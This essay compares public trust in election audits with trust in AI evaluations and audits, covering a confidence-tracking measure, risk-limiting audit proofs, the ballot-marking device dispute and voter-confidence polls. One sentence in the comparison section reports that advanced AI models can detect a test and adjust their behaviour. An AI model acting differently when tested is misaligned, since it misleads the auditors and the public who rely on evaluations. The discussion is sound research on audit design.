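# Perceived and Actual Integrity in AI Evaluation and Audits: Lessons from Elections

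## Trust, trustworthiness, and the audits of elections and AI

An audit checks a claim, a system or an organisation against evidence and a standard. Accountants audit company accounts, election officials audit vote counts, and a young profession audits artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the companies that build them. The auditor looks for errors, which somebody may then correct. An audit also influences the many people who never see the evidence and hear only that an audit took place and how it came out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) quotes an older accounting study by Pentland, which says that auditing turns an untrustworthy state of affairs into one that the public "can be comfortable with".

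An audit can reassure the public more or less than its rigor warrants. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. One of its examples is Local Law 144, a New York City law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet the legal requirements and still not fully assess whether the tool is biased. The opposite case, in which effective testing does little to reassure the public, draws less attention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that government institutes in the UK and the US tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This made the models safer, but most of their users probably never heard about the testing or the fixes.

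The practical problem is to design evaluations and audits so that public confidence goes up when a system is safe and down when it is not.

### Who checks whom

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, for instance whether a model will help a user break into a computer network. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit can include evaluations, but it can also cover things a benchmark does not measure, such as whether a company guards its model against theft.

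A company that checks itself carries out a first-party audit. A third-party audit needs an auditor who is independent of the auditee, the organisation being examined. At present, a company auditing itself has full access but also a motive to overlook problems, while outsiders without that motive often lack the access they need to judge the risk.

Elections have counterparts to both kinds of check. Before polling day, officials run test ballots through the counting machines, which amounts to an evaluation. After the election, many American states compare a sample of ballots with the reported count, which is an audit. The office that ran the election usually also runs the audit, so by the AI definition it would often count as first-party. Evidence that outsiders can inspect largely takes the place of the independent auditor used elsewhere. In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard,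 Benaloh and colleagues (2017) assume that people with a stake in the outcome cannot necessarily trust the voters, the officials or the machines, and they ask for a system in which any observer could verify the result.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust in Elections*, the political scientist Charles Stewart (2022) distinguishes an election's trustworthiness from the public's trust in it, two ideas that ordinary talk about "trust in elections" conflates. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a reasonable, impartial observer would agree that the declared winner actually won and that officials followed the rules in conducting the election. Trust is the conclusion people reach about how the process worked, based partly on what they saw at the polling place, partly on what they hear from friends and neighbours, and partly on what the media and political leaders tell them. Most of these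 influences have no necessary connection with the quality of the count, so trust can change even when trustworthiness does not.

Two more general terms extend the distinction to AI. Actual integrity is the degree to which a result or a safety claim is correct and rests on a sound process. Perceived integrity is the degree to which people believe that the result or claim meets both conditions. The standard of Stewart's impartial observer differs slightly from actual integrity because the observer needs evidence. If a correct count left no evidence, a reasonable observer would have no grounds to endorse it. Bernhard and colleagues likewise write that a correct outcome is not enough and that a rational person needs evidence to be convinced.

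If trust and trustworthiness can vary separately, people can go wrong in two ways. The political scientist Pippa Norris's *Trustworthy Elections* (2025) describes cynical citizens, who believe that free and fair contests are fraudulent, and credulous citizens, who accept manipulated contests as legitimate. Her example of cynicism is the belief among Donald Trump's supporters that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election, and she gives Russia as an example of credulity. Her earlier *Trust in Government Redux* (2022) contrasts both errors with a skeptical orientation, the capacity to judge accurately whether an institution deserves trust, so a skeptic in this sense may trust a great deal.

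For AI, the weapons scanners of the Massachusetts company Evolv come close to a case of credulous trust. Evolv marketed them as AI-powered, and thousands of schools use them. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the company had deceptively advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons. The BBC had already reported a stabbing at a New York school that used them. It also reported that Evolv had falsely claimed the UK government had tested and approved the technology. Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations, and the company stressed that the regulator had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its product. According to NYU's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action*, schools stayed with Evolv and reported successful detections. But a scanner can detect many weapons and still miss some that parents expect it to find.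 Any credulity was therefore more about Evolv's claims than about the scanners themselves.

When a certified product later fails, though, it doesn't always mean that people were credulous to trust the certification. LiteLLM, a software gateway to more than 100 AI models, was advertising two security certifications when attackers slipped malicious versions of its package onto a public repository in March 2026. TechInformed reported that the breach ran through a compromised security scanner in the company's release process. It also described a separate public dispute about Delve, the compliance firm that had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. In response to an anonymous post, Delve denied issuing fake audit reports. The breach does not settle that dispute, because a company with impeccable auditors could have used the same scanner.

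Cynical distrust of AI is easier to show with an invented case. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans. An independent laboratory tests it on past patients and finds that it catches tumours the radiologists missed, but the doctors ignore it because another company's earlier product embarrassed them. Some patients then get their diagnosis late, and the software will not appear in any incident report. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, call this rejection of a safe and reliable system undertrust, and they note that in medicine it can itself do harm. In a real case outside AI, some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than measles.

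### Measuring whether confidence tracks soundness

Most surveys report how many people are confident. That number cannot distinguish a well-informed public from a credulous one, since both may be very confident when things are going well. A better measure compares confidence across the two states of the world. Tracking is the share of people who are confident when a system is sound, minus the share who are confident when it is unsound:

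$$T = P(\text{confident} \mid \text{sound}) - P(\text{confident} \mid \text{unsound})$$

Tracking is 100 points if everyone trusts sound systems and nobody trusts unsound ones. It is zero if soundness makes no difference to trust, as when everyone trusts every system or nobody trusts any. It is negative if people trust unsound systems more than sound ones, which could happen where careless companies advertise better than careful ones.

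In a hypothetical example, 90% of AI systems are sound, and there are two audit regimes, each a set of rules for how auditors check systems and what they publish. Under regime A, 80% of people are confident in a sound system and 75% in an unsound one. Under regime B, the figures are 60% and 15%.

| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when the system is sound | 80% | 60% |
| Confident when the system is unsound | 75% | 15% |
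| Tracking | 5 points | 45 points |
| Average confidence | 79.5% | 55.5% |
| Misplaced confidence, as a share of all judgments | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Misplaced doubt, as a share of all judgments | 18% | 36% |

The averages weight each regime's two figures by how common sound and unsound systems are. For A, the average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 79.5. A government that judged the regimes by opinion poll would choose A, whose average is 24 points higher. It would do so whatever the mix of systems, because A's public is more confident in sound and unsound systems alike. Yet under A, the news that a system is unsound lowers trust only from 80% to 75%.

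The last two rows complicate the verdict. People misjudge a system 25.5% of the time under regime A and 37.5% of the time under regime B, because B leaves many people doubtful about the sound systems that make up most of the market. Moving from A to B removes 6 points of misplaced confidence but adds 18 points of misplaced doubt, so it is worthwhile only if each case of misplaced confidence does more than three times as much harm as a case of misplaced doubt. That condition is easy to meet for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but probably not for a spam filter. The comparison also depends on how many systems are sound. If only half were, people would be wrong 47.5% of the time under A and 27.5% under B. Tracking measures how strongly confidence responds to soundness, so anyone choosing a regime must also consider how much harm each kind of error does.

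The idea has a close precedent in research on individual users. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts the interface will often be right. But if somebody secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user's trust would not change, which shows that it was never warranted. The paper therefore proposes measuring trust, changing the model's real trustworthiness (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

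The same warning applies to tracking. If sound systems come from famous companies and people trust famous companies, the formula will return a high value, but that value will drop as soon as a famous company cuts corners. A convincing measurement therefore varies soundness and holds the rest fixed, which is feasible in a laboratory. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers typically manipulate how good an AI tool is and record how far users rely on it. It adds that the field measures trust and reliance in largely the same way, although they are distinct concepts. Election researchers cannot compromise a national election to see whether voters notice, and a voter who distrusts the count has no other count to rely on. They must instead use stated confidence, hypothetical scenarios and comparisons between countries.

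Another obstacle is that the second term of the formula requires knowing which systems are unsound. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explained why this is much harder than polling. A fraud that anyone can detect fails at once, so untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide their untrustworthiness.

### Does trustworthiness come first?

O'Neill is also the source of the rule "Trustworthiness before trust", which Bernhard and colleagues place at the head of their requirements for secure voting. In the lecture, O'Neill reasons that an institution cannot directly create trust, because other people give or withhold it, but can be trustworthy and provide evidence that it is. Audits deserve to be associated with trust only because good ones support trustworthiness and show where it is present or absent. Forms of audit that encourage trust in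 the untrustworthy are "not worth having". Regime A fails by this standard, even if polls show that the public trusts it.

Perceived integrity also matters, because an election settles who governs only if the losing side accepts that it lost. By Stewart's account, the American procedures for establishing the result held almost without fail in 2020, but a crowd still invaded the Capitol in support of the claim of fraud. Stewart doubts that a trustworthy system can last indefinitely in such conditions, because distrust builds pressure on the people who run it to stop being impartial. If that is right, trust helps keep elections trustworthy, as well as being a response to them.

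Something similar may hold for AI. Safe systems go unused if nobody trusts them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes a further harm, using the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". If careful and careless developers use the same marketing language, buyers cannot tell them apart and discount the claims of both, so the careful developer cannot recover the cost of its care. The paper cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey shows that confidence is low, but whether it is too low depends on how responsible the companies are, which a survey of attitudes cannot measure.

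These considerations make the case for a reassurance campaign stronger than O'Neill's rule might suggest. If 90% of systems are sound and a campaign raises confidence by ten points in sound and unsound systems alike, then on average it removes 9 points of misplaced doubt and adds 1 point of misplaced confidence. An election official who is sure that the local count is accurate might well find that trade-off worthwhile.

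The bargain is flawed because the 90% is not fixed. In O'Neill's account, audit both gives institutions an incentive to perform well and informs the wider public. If customers are nearly as confident in a system that failed its audit as in one that passed, a developer has less to lose by cutting corners, and the share of sound systems is likely to fall. Across-the-board reassurance does not make confidence track audit results any more closely, so it does not restore the incentive. It also uses up credibility that officials will need when something does go wrong.

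So the rule still holds as a limit on how institutions may raise confidence: they should use evidence that would have lowered it had the system been unsound. The rule works less well as a timetable, in which an institution first becomes trustworthy and then waits to be trusted, because the loser of an election has to decide within weeks whether to concede. O'Neill did not really propose such a timetable. She observed that public trust had fallen during two or three decades of tighter accountability, though the fall may have had other causes, and she partly blamed reports that ordinary people cannot use. An institution that performs well but offers the public no usable evidence may lose trust as a result. She also rejected the practice of giving audits to professionals and only public relations to everyone else. On that view, making the evidence intelligible is part of the auditor's work.

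### Why compare AI with elections

Elections are a useful comparison because people have long studied both public trust in the count and whether the count is right. Pollsters have asked Americans about their confidence in the count since the disputed Florida recount of 2000, and hand counts of paper ballots provide a separate check on its accuracy. Statisticians have also designed the risk-limiting audit, which has a proven limit on the chance that it fails to correct a wrong outcome. Election officials also have to convince people who have strong reasons to disbelieve them, and AI auditors will face a similar audience among a company's rivals and critics.

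Auditing an AI system differs greatly from auditing an election. Well-kept paper ballots can settle the narrow question of who won, but no comparable record can settle whether an AI system is safe in all the uses people will find for it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced AI models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour, a problem that does not arise in counting ballots. Votes also stay as they were cast, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

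## Mathematical proof: what a risk-limiting audit guarantees

Because paper ballots do not change, it is possible to prove a limit on how often an audit of them will fail. A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until every ballot has been counted by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. If the limit is 5% and the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result. "Outcome" here means who won, not the vote tally, which *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) calls practically impossible to get exactly right.

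Older audits offer no such guarantee. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) reviewed state laws and found that 25 American states required some kind of hand count after an election. Most commonly, officials counted a fixed share of precincts or machines (1% of precincts in California) and stopped. These laws had no sound rule for deciding how many discrepancies were too many. Officials couldn't treat every discrepancy as cause for alarm, because almost any large audit finds a few faint pen marks that a machine and a person read differently. Auditors used to ask whether they would probably find at least one error if the outcome were wrong. Hall and colleagues instead have them ask whether, if the outcome were wrong, they would probably have found *more* error than they did. In a risk-limiting audit, they keep counting until the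 answer is yes. The paper reports the first four audits of this kind, which three California counties ran in 2008 with methods that the statistician Philip Stark had developed.

### From sealed boxes to a full count

Before anyone draws a ballot, officials secure the voted ballots under lock and seal, and a compliance audit checks that the collection is complete and untampered with. Officials also draw up a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box or batch contains. Auditors use it to find the paper ballot that matches a random number. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give the example of 822 ballots in batches of 230, 312 and 280. If auditors number them in order, ballot 254 is the 24th in the second batch.

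Officials publish the results before they choose the sample, because a cheat who knew which ballots the auditors would examine could safely miscount the rest. They usually choose the sample by rolling ten-sided dice in public. The digits form a seed, a starting number that a published algorithm expands into as many random-looking numbers as the audit needs. An observer who wrote down the digits can run the same algorithm and check that the auditors fetched the right ballots. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, each of the four people present supplied two digits, so that no single person could rig the draw. Lindeman and Stark advise against drawing slips of paper or using proprietary software such as Excel, since observers cannot easily confirm that either method gives every ballot an equal chance.

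The auditors then find the ballots and read them by hand. *Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) estimates that this takes about two minutes per ballot. The auditors keep a running measure of the evidence, stopping if it is strong enough and drawing more ballots if it is not. They may also switch to a full hand count at any point. If a full hand count disagrees with the reported result, the hand count replaces it. A sample alone can never overturn a result because, as Hall and colleagues explain, changing results on statistical grounds alone could turn a right outcome into a wrong one.

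### The ballot-polling test

In a ballot-polling audit, the auditors look at the votes on the sampled ballots and ignore how the machines read them. Appel and Stark compare it to an exit poll in which everyone answers truthfully. The standard test, from *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012), adapts a sequential method by the statistician Abraham Wald.

Suppose there are two candidates, and the reported winner's share of their combined vote is $s$, which is more than one half. The auditors start a running score $T$ at 1. They draw a ballot at random, update the score, put the ballot back and draw again:

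$$T \leftarrow \begin{cases} T \times 2s & \text{if the ballot is for the reported winner} \\ T \times 2(1-s) & \text{if it is for the reported loser} \end{cases}$$

A ballot with no valid vote does not change the score. The audit stops and confirms the result when $T$ reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the risk limit. For a 5% limit, that threshold is 20.

A ballot's multiplier is the probability of drawing it if the reported share is right, divided by the probability of drawing it if the contest was a tie. For a ballot for the winner, those probabilities are $s$ and one half, so the multiplier is $2s$. A score of 20 therefore means that the ballots drawn so far are 20 times as probable under the reported result as under a tie.

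In a contest reported as 60-40, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. Seventeen ballots in a row for the winner would take the score past 20. A real sample also includes ballots for the loser, so the score climbs slowly and unevenly. With more than two candidates, the auditors run the same test for the winner against each loser, using one sample for all the tests.

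### Why a wrong outcome rarely survives

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose first that the contest was really a tie, so that each draw is equally likely to go either way. The average multiplier is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2s + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2(1-s) = 1$$

and the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game, which rises and falls but on average stays where it started. Now suppose that the reported winner lost, with a true share $\theta$ below one half. The average multiplier becomes

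$$\theta\times 2s + (1-\theta)\times 2(1-s) = 1-(2s-1)(1-2\theta)$$

which is less than 1, because both brackets are positive. The gambler is now playing a losing game.

Suppose the gambler starts with one dollar, can never go into debt, and stops on reaching 20 dollars. Let $p$ be the chance of reaching 20 dollars. Since the game is fair at best, the gambler's average holding can never exceed the original dollar. The outcomes in which the gambler reaches 20 dollars alone contribute $20p$ dollars to that average, so $20p$ is at most 1 and $p$ is at most 5%. The same argument with $1/\alpha$ in place of 20 gives a chance of at most $\alpha$. The general result is Ville's inequality, which Stark uses to replace Wald's more complicated proof.

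So if the wrong candidate was declared the winner, the score reaches the stopping point with probability at most $\alpha$. Otherwise the audit goes on to a full hand count, which finds the real winner. The bound holds whether the miscount came from a bug, a badly set scanner or a hacker, because the proof doesn't depend on the cause. It also holds however often the auditors check the score. In an ordinary significance test, checking after every observation and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false positives, but this proof covers every point at which the auditors could stop.

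The proof doesn't require the reported share to be accurate, either, although a badly wrong share can require checking many more ballots than necessary. If the winner received 60% but the machines reported 70%, the score tends to drift down, and in some of Stark's simulations the test needed more than 10 million ballots to confirm a correct winner. His newer test, ALPHA, re-estimates the share from the ballots already drawn and needed only a few hundred in the same case. The proof still holds as long as each new estimate uses only ballots drawn earlier.

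The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit misses a wrong result *if* there is one. People easily mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong, a misreading Lindeman and Stark warn against. If one contest in a hundred were misreported, audits with a 5% limit would leave the wrong result in at most one contest in 2,000. Even specialists misread the limit, as Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) do in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* when they describe a 4% limit as 96% confidence that the result was correct.

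The audit always upholds a correct result, since even a full count would confirm it, and upholds a wrong one at most 5% of the time. If the public believed a reported result exactly when the audit upheld it, the tracking measure would be at least 95 points.

Bernhard and colleagues point out that a trivial procedure satisfies the same definition. At a 5% risk limit, it amounts to rolling a twenty-sided die and counting every ballot by hand unless the die shows a one. This meets the limit, but if the die does show a one, nobody examines any ballots, and a skeptical loser has no evidence to look at. The ballot-polling test is better because it saves labour when the result is right and stops only after observers have seen a sample that favours the winner.

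### How many ballots it takes

The length of an audit is easiest to estimate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the score has to rise from 0 to $\ln 20$, about 3.0. In an accurately reported 60-40 contest, each ballot adds $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8$ on average, or about 0.020. Dividing 3.0 by 0.020, with a small allowance for overshooting the target, gives about 154 ballots. The same calculation gives about 608 ballots at 55-45 and about 15,000 at 51-49. The averages in Stark's simulations were close, at 149, 598 and 14,930.

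As a rule of thumb, the number of ballots to check is about 6 divided by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. The formula does not depend on how many people voted. In the 2008 presidential election, California cast 13.7 million ballots and reported 61.1% for Barack Obama. Lindeman and Stark calculated that an audit with a 10% risk limit would have needed to check roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues put the median expected sample at 307 ballots per state.

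This is very convenient for large elections but much less so for small ones. A town with 2,000 votes split 51-49 would do better to count them all.

### Comparing ballots with the machine's own records

Auditors can examine far fewer ballots if the voting system can report how it read each one. In a ballot-level comparison audit, officials first publish these readings, known as cast-vote records. Auditors check that the records add up to the announced result, then draw ballots at random and compare each with its record. Stark likens this to auditing an expense report, where the auditor checks the addition, then compares a sample of entries with the receipts.

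Comparison needs fewer ballots than polling because each ballot is more informative. In a poll of a 51-49 contest, a ballot for the loser is almost as likely as one for the winner, so each ballot carries very little information. In a comparison, nearly every ballot should match its record, so a mismatch is informative. Suppose the reported margin is 2% of all ballots. Misreading one vote for the loser as a vote for the winner changes the margin by two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 1% of the ballots to produce a false winner. If they had, the probability that 300 random ballots would all match is at most about 5%. In general, comparison requires a sample of about 6 divided by the margin, while polling requires about 6 divided by the margin squared.

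Appel and Stark give a slightly more cautious rule for a 5% risk limit, which is to divide 7 by the diluted margin. The diluted margin is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots in the pile, including blank ones. With no blank ballots, the rule gives 35 ballots at 60-40, 70 at 55-45 and 350 at 51-49. Their real example is California's 2018 primary for governor, where the second-placed candidate led the third by 8.76% of the ballots. Confirming that lead would have taken about 80 ballots with a comparison audit and 443 with a polling audit.

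Errors in the machine's records lengthen the audit but don't automatically force a full count. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit, auditors of a contest with a 5% diluted margin need to check 96 ballots if they all match the machine's records. If the machine missed a vote for a loser, they need to check 28 more. If it recorded a vote for a loser as a vote for the winner, which a working machine should almost never do, they need to check 140 more.

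Dalela and colleagues give two examples of how small the samples can be. After the 2020 election, Denver's audit required 523 of 393,826 ballots at a risk limit of 4%. A hypothetical comparison audit of Kenya's 2017 presidential election would have needed 166 of 15,593,050 ballots at a stricter limit of 1%, provided it found no discrepancies. Kenya's sample would have been about a third the size of Denver's, even though Kenya had about 40 times as many ballots. The arithmetic is sound, but such small samples can lower voters' confidence.

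Comparison demands more of the equipment because each record must be linked to its ballot, which many older systems cannot do. Linking can also endanger the secret ballot, since a polling-place scanner may store ballots in nearly the order people voted. Merced County's system could not report individual ballots, so the county photographed all 7,120 of them and a doctoral student wrote software to read the images. The student's count and the official count had the same winners, so if the student's winners were right, the official ones were too. Nobody had to trust the student, because the auditors checked 198 ballots against the student's readings. Every one matched, and the audit stopped.

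### What the proof takes for granted

Everything so far assumes that a full hand count of the paper trail would show who really won. Bernhard and colleagues define the "correct" outcome, for the audit's purposes, as the one that a full count of the paper trail would show, regardless of what had happened to the paper.

Suppose a county correctly reports a 51,000 to 49,000 win, and someone then steals 3,000 of the winner's ballots from the warehouse. The remaining ballots favour the loser by 49,000 to 48,000. The audit will probably fail to confirm the result and go to a full hand count, which will replace the right winner with the wrong one, even though each step is statistically proper. Simply counting the sheets would expose the theft, because there would be 97,000 instead of 100,000.

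That job belongs to the compliance audit. Appel and Stark list what it should include:

- **Ballot accounting.** The ballots sent to each polling place should equal those cast, spoiled and left unused, and the ballots cast should not outnumber the voters who signed in. Officials should count the physical paper, since a voting system cannot vouch for itself. Hall and colleagues mention a system in Humboldt County, California, whose database silently dropped 197 ballots.
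- **Eligibility.** Auditors should check the signatures on postal votes and confirm that officials counted every valid provisional ballot and no invalid ones. They should also check that each voter received the ballot for the right district.
- **Custody.** Auditors should compare seal numbers with the log, watch the surveillance video of the storeroom, and confirm that at least two staff members accompanied any ballots that were not locked up or under surveillance.

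None of these checks produces a number like 5%. Someone has to judge what a forged signature or a missing hour of video means, and the risk limit applies only if they judge correctly. Lindeman and Stark write that without convincing evidence about custody, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". In 2017 Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate laws for preserving the paper and producing evidence that officials had preserved it. In *Risk-Limiting Audits*, a guide for election officials around the world, Shein and Brown (2021) write that the method depends heavily on a secure audit trail and on people's trust in that security.

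Even with perfect custody, a paper ballot that a computer printed and the voter never read may have been wrong before it went into the box.

### Who can prove that something went wrong?

Election-security researchers call a voting system software independent if an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A paperless touchscreen machine fails this test because altered software could change the votes, and there would be no other record of them. A system is *strongly* software independent if officials can also recover the right outcome without holding a new election.

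Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* that this definition leaves out the important question of who detects a fault. A voter who sees the wrong name on a printed ballot has detected a fault, but may be unable to convince anyone else. The paper therefore adds two requirements. A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault changes the outcome, it can always produce *public* evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is, despite any malfunctions.

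Each property helps prevent one of the two mistakes that Norris describes. Without contestability, people may go on believing a false result because nobody can show that it is false. If a result isn't defensible, a losing candidate can falsely claim that the machines were rigged, and honest officials can't refute it.

Hand-marked paper ballots pass both tests if officials guard and audit them properly. Suppose a hacker rearranges the printed ballot so that the scanner counts a mark beside candidate A's name as a vote for B. A person reading the ballot still sees a mark beside A. The audit will probably lead to a full count, and witnesses can watch officials count the ballots and find the right winner.

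### The dispute over ballot-marking devices

A ballot-marking device is a computer, usually with a touchscreen, that prints a completed ballot for the voter to check and cast. Georgia, Los Angeles County and Philadelphia have bought them for everyone who votes in person. The printout looks like the paper record that a risk-limiting audit needs, but a hacked device could show one name on the screen and print another. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues observe in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that a post-election audit cannot find this kind of cheating, so security depends on voters noticing it.

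Most voters probably will not check their printed ballots carefully enough to catch an error. Appel and colleagues cite a study of a Tennessee polling place in 2018, where about half the voters did not look at their printed ballots and the rest spent about four seconds on a ballot with 18 or more choices. They also cite an experiment in which researchers rigged real devices in a mock polling place to change one vote on every ballot. Only 6.6% of the participants told a poll worker that something was wrong.

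Appel and colleagues then work through an attack. A hacked device changes 5% of the votes in a contest. If 10% of voters check their ballots carefully, and half of those notice the wrong name, then 0.25% of all voters, or one in 400, will ask for a new ballot. The other 4.75% of votes stay changed, which moves the margin by 9.5 points, since each one takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. (The paper gives 9.75 points, which counts each corrected vote only once.)

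An official has no good way to respond when one voter in 400 complains. The voters may have touched the wrong name by accident, and nobody else saw what they touched. If the official cancelled the election, a small group of liars could cancel any election they disliked. An investigation might prove that a device was hacked but could never rule it out, and even a confession from the hacker would not reveal who had won. The paper concludes that these systems are neither contestable nor defensible, and that voters who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so.

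The fullest reply, *On the security of ballot marking devices* by the computer scientist Dan Wallach (2019), begins with voters who have trouble using pen and paper, including people with low vision, limited hand control or difficulty reading. Federal and state laws generally require accessible equipment. Ballot marking devices also prevent people from voting for too many candidates and can warn them about a contest they skipped. Hand-marked ballots have problems too. In Broward County, Florida, in 2018, a poor layout may have led many voters to miss the Senate race.

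Both sides cite the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota. Wallach recalls the litigation over individual ambiguous ballots. Appel and Stark answer that only about one ballot in 10,000 had marks that the state's canvassing board could not interpret. That is about 240 of 2.4 million ballots, which would be trivial in most elections but could matter in a race that close.

Wallach also disputes how many voters would notice a change. In earlier experiments at Rice University, between a third and a half of participants spotted errors that researchers had planted on a machine's summary screen. But the 6.6% figure is the better guide to this attack because it comes from printed ballots rather than a screen. Wallach's stronger proposals do not depend much on voters. Manufacturers could remove the barcodes that some devices print, which voters cannot read, so that the text is the only record. Election officials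 could track how many voters ask for replacement ballots and test devices at random during the election.

Compromise is possible because Appel and colleagues object mainly to giving the devices to everyone. If 2% of voters used them, a hacker who changed all their ballots could shift the margin by at most 4 points, too little to change the winner of any contest with a wider margin. The people who need the devices would still bear more of the risk than other voters. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, expected the devices to stay in use for the foreseeable future and looked to revised federal guidelines for better security (CDT 2022).

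### Testing a machine beforehand

Officials test ballot printers before polling day, in what they call logic and accuracy testing, but malicious software can check the clock and start misprinting ballots only on election day. Appel and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were programmed to run cleanly during emissions tests. Wallach describes a subtler version, the "secret knock", in which the software works correctly until someone enters an input that no tester would think of, such as an odd write-in name.

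Wallach's live audits are meant to close this gap. Auditors turn up unannounced on election day, use a device as a voter would, and keep the printed ballot out of the box. If the device alters a fraction $p$ of ballots at random, the chance of catching it in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a device cheats on 1% of ballots, 300 tests have a 95% chance of detecting it, however many people vote. Catching one machine anywhere in the county would establish a serious problem.

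*They may look and look, yet not see* (Stark and Xie, 2019) accepts the formula but rejects its assumption that the device alters votes at random. An attacker who wants Alice to beat Bob will leave Alice's voters alone. The attacker can also program the device to alter votes only when a voter uses the audio interface, chooses a large font, reads in another language or takes longer than ten minutes. Testers seldom imitate such voters, and some of them cannot easily check the printout. Counting only broad features of how a person might use the device, the paper finds about 6 million possible combinations on optimistic assumptions and $3.4\times10^{48}$ on more realistic ones. Testers could concentrate on the most common combinations if they knew how people really vote, but learning that would mean watching voters more closely than the law allows. Capacity also limits testing, because a device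 serves about 140 voters a day and 300 tests on one machine would take more than two full days of voting.

Officials also cannot reliably detect an attack by watching for unusual numbers of replacement ballots. In a contest with a one-point margin, an attacker needs to change only 0.5% of the votes. If 7% of the affected voters notice, the attack produces 35 extra replacements per 100,000 voters. Even if only 0.5% of voters normally spoil a ballot, those 100,000 voters would need about 500 replacements without any attack, and that number varies by chance. Stark and Xie calculate that officials would need at least 451,411 voters to keep both missed attacks and false alarms to 5%, or 37,334 if 25% of affected voters noticed. The median turnout among American election jurisdictions in 2020 was 4,470. It would also be easy to cause a false alarm on purpose by encouraging supporters to spoil their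 ballots.

These figures apply when a determined attacker knows how the officials test. A few hundred varied tests are well worth running to catch an ordinary programming mistake that affects many voters alike. Stark and Xie respond that a skilled attacker can imitate a rare bug, so a method that misses the attacker may miss the bug as well.

Even if testing caught every faulty machine, a failed test would show only that some votes may be wrong, not which ones or who should have won, and the only remedy might be a new election. If voters marked the paper ballots themselves, an outcome audit can use those ballots to identify the right winner when the reported one is wrong. Auditors also don't have to guess when rigged software will alter votes, because they examine ballots already cast in one election. Testers, by contrast, have to predict how a machine will behave in situations that have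 not happened yet, as does anyone evaluating an AI model before its release.

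## Opinion surveys: what voters' confidence depends on

Even a reliable audit can guide public confidence only if people base their opinion of the result on it, and few voters do. In American surveys, confidence in a count depends strongly on whether the respondent's candidate won, and much less on how well officials ran the election.

### The standard question

Pollsters usually ask people how confident they are that officials counted their vote as they intended. They may also ask about votes in the county, the state or the whole country, or ask before polling day how confident people are that votes will be counted as intended. These questions are about how competently officials count votes. Stewart notes that pollsters in other countries more often ask whether the whole system is fair.

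The share of voters reported as confident depends on which answers the pollster counts as confident. After the November 2026 midterms, the Pew Research Center found that 63% of voters were very confident in the count of their own ballot and about 90% were at least somewhat confident, according to a news report, *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026). Either figure could be reported as the share of confident voters, so results from different pollsters are comparable only if they count the same answers.

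Voters who cast a secret ballot cannot identify it afterward, so when asked whether it was counted properly, they have to infer the answer, often from their visit to the polling place. In a 2020 survey of 18,200 registered voters that Stewart reports, 94% of in-person voters agreed that their experience had been mostly positive. Of those who agreed, 94% were confident in the count of their own vote, compared with 68% of those who had a worse experience. Part of this gap may exist because distrustful voters were quicker to call the experience bad. Friendly staff and a working scanner are also weak evidence of an accurate count, because the visit would be just as pleasant if the scanner were running altered software.

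### Two decades of American polls

Stewart and the political scientist Michael Sances collected the polls on this subject from 2000 to 2012, and Stewart later extended the series to 2020. Over the two decades, the share of people who gave the most confident answer available was typically about 40 percentage points higher for their own vote than for the nation's votes, although the gap had narrowed to 30 points by 2016 (54% against 24%).

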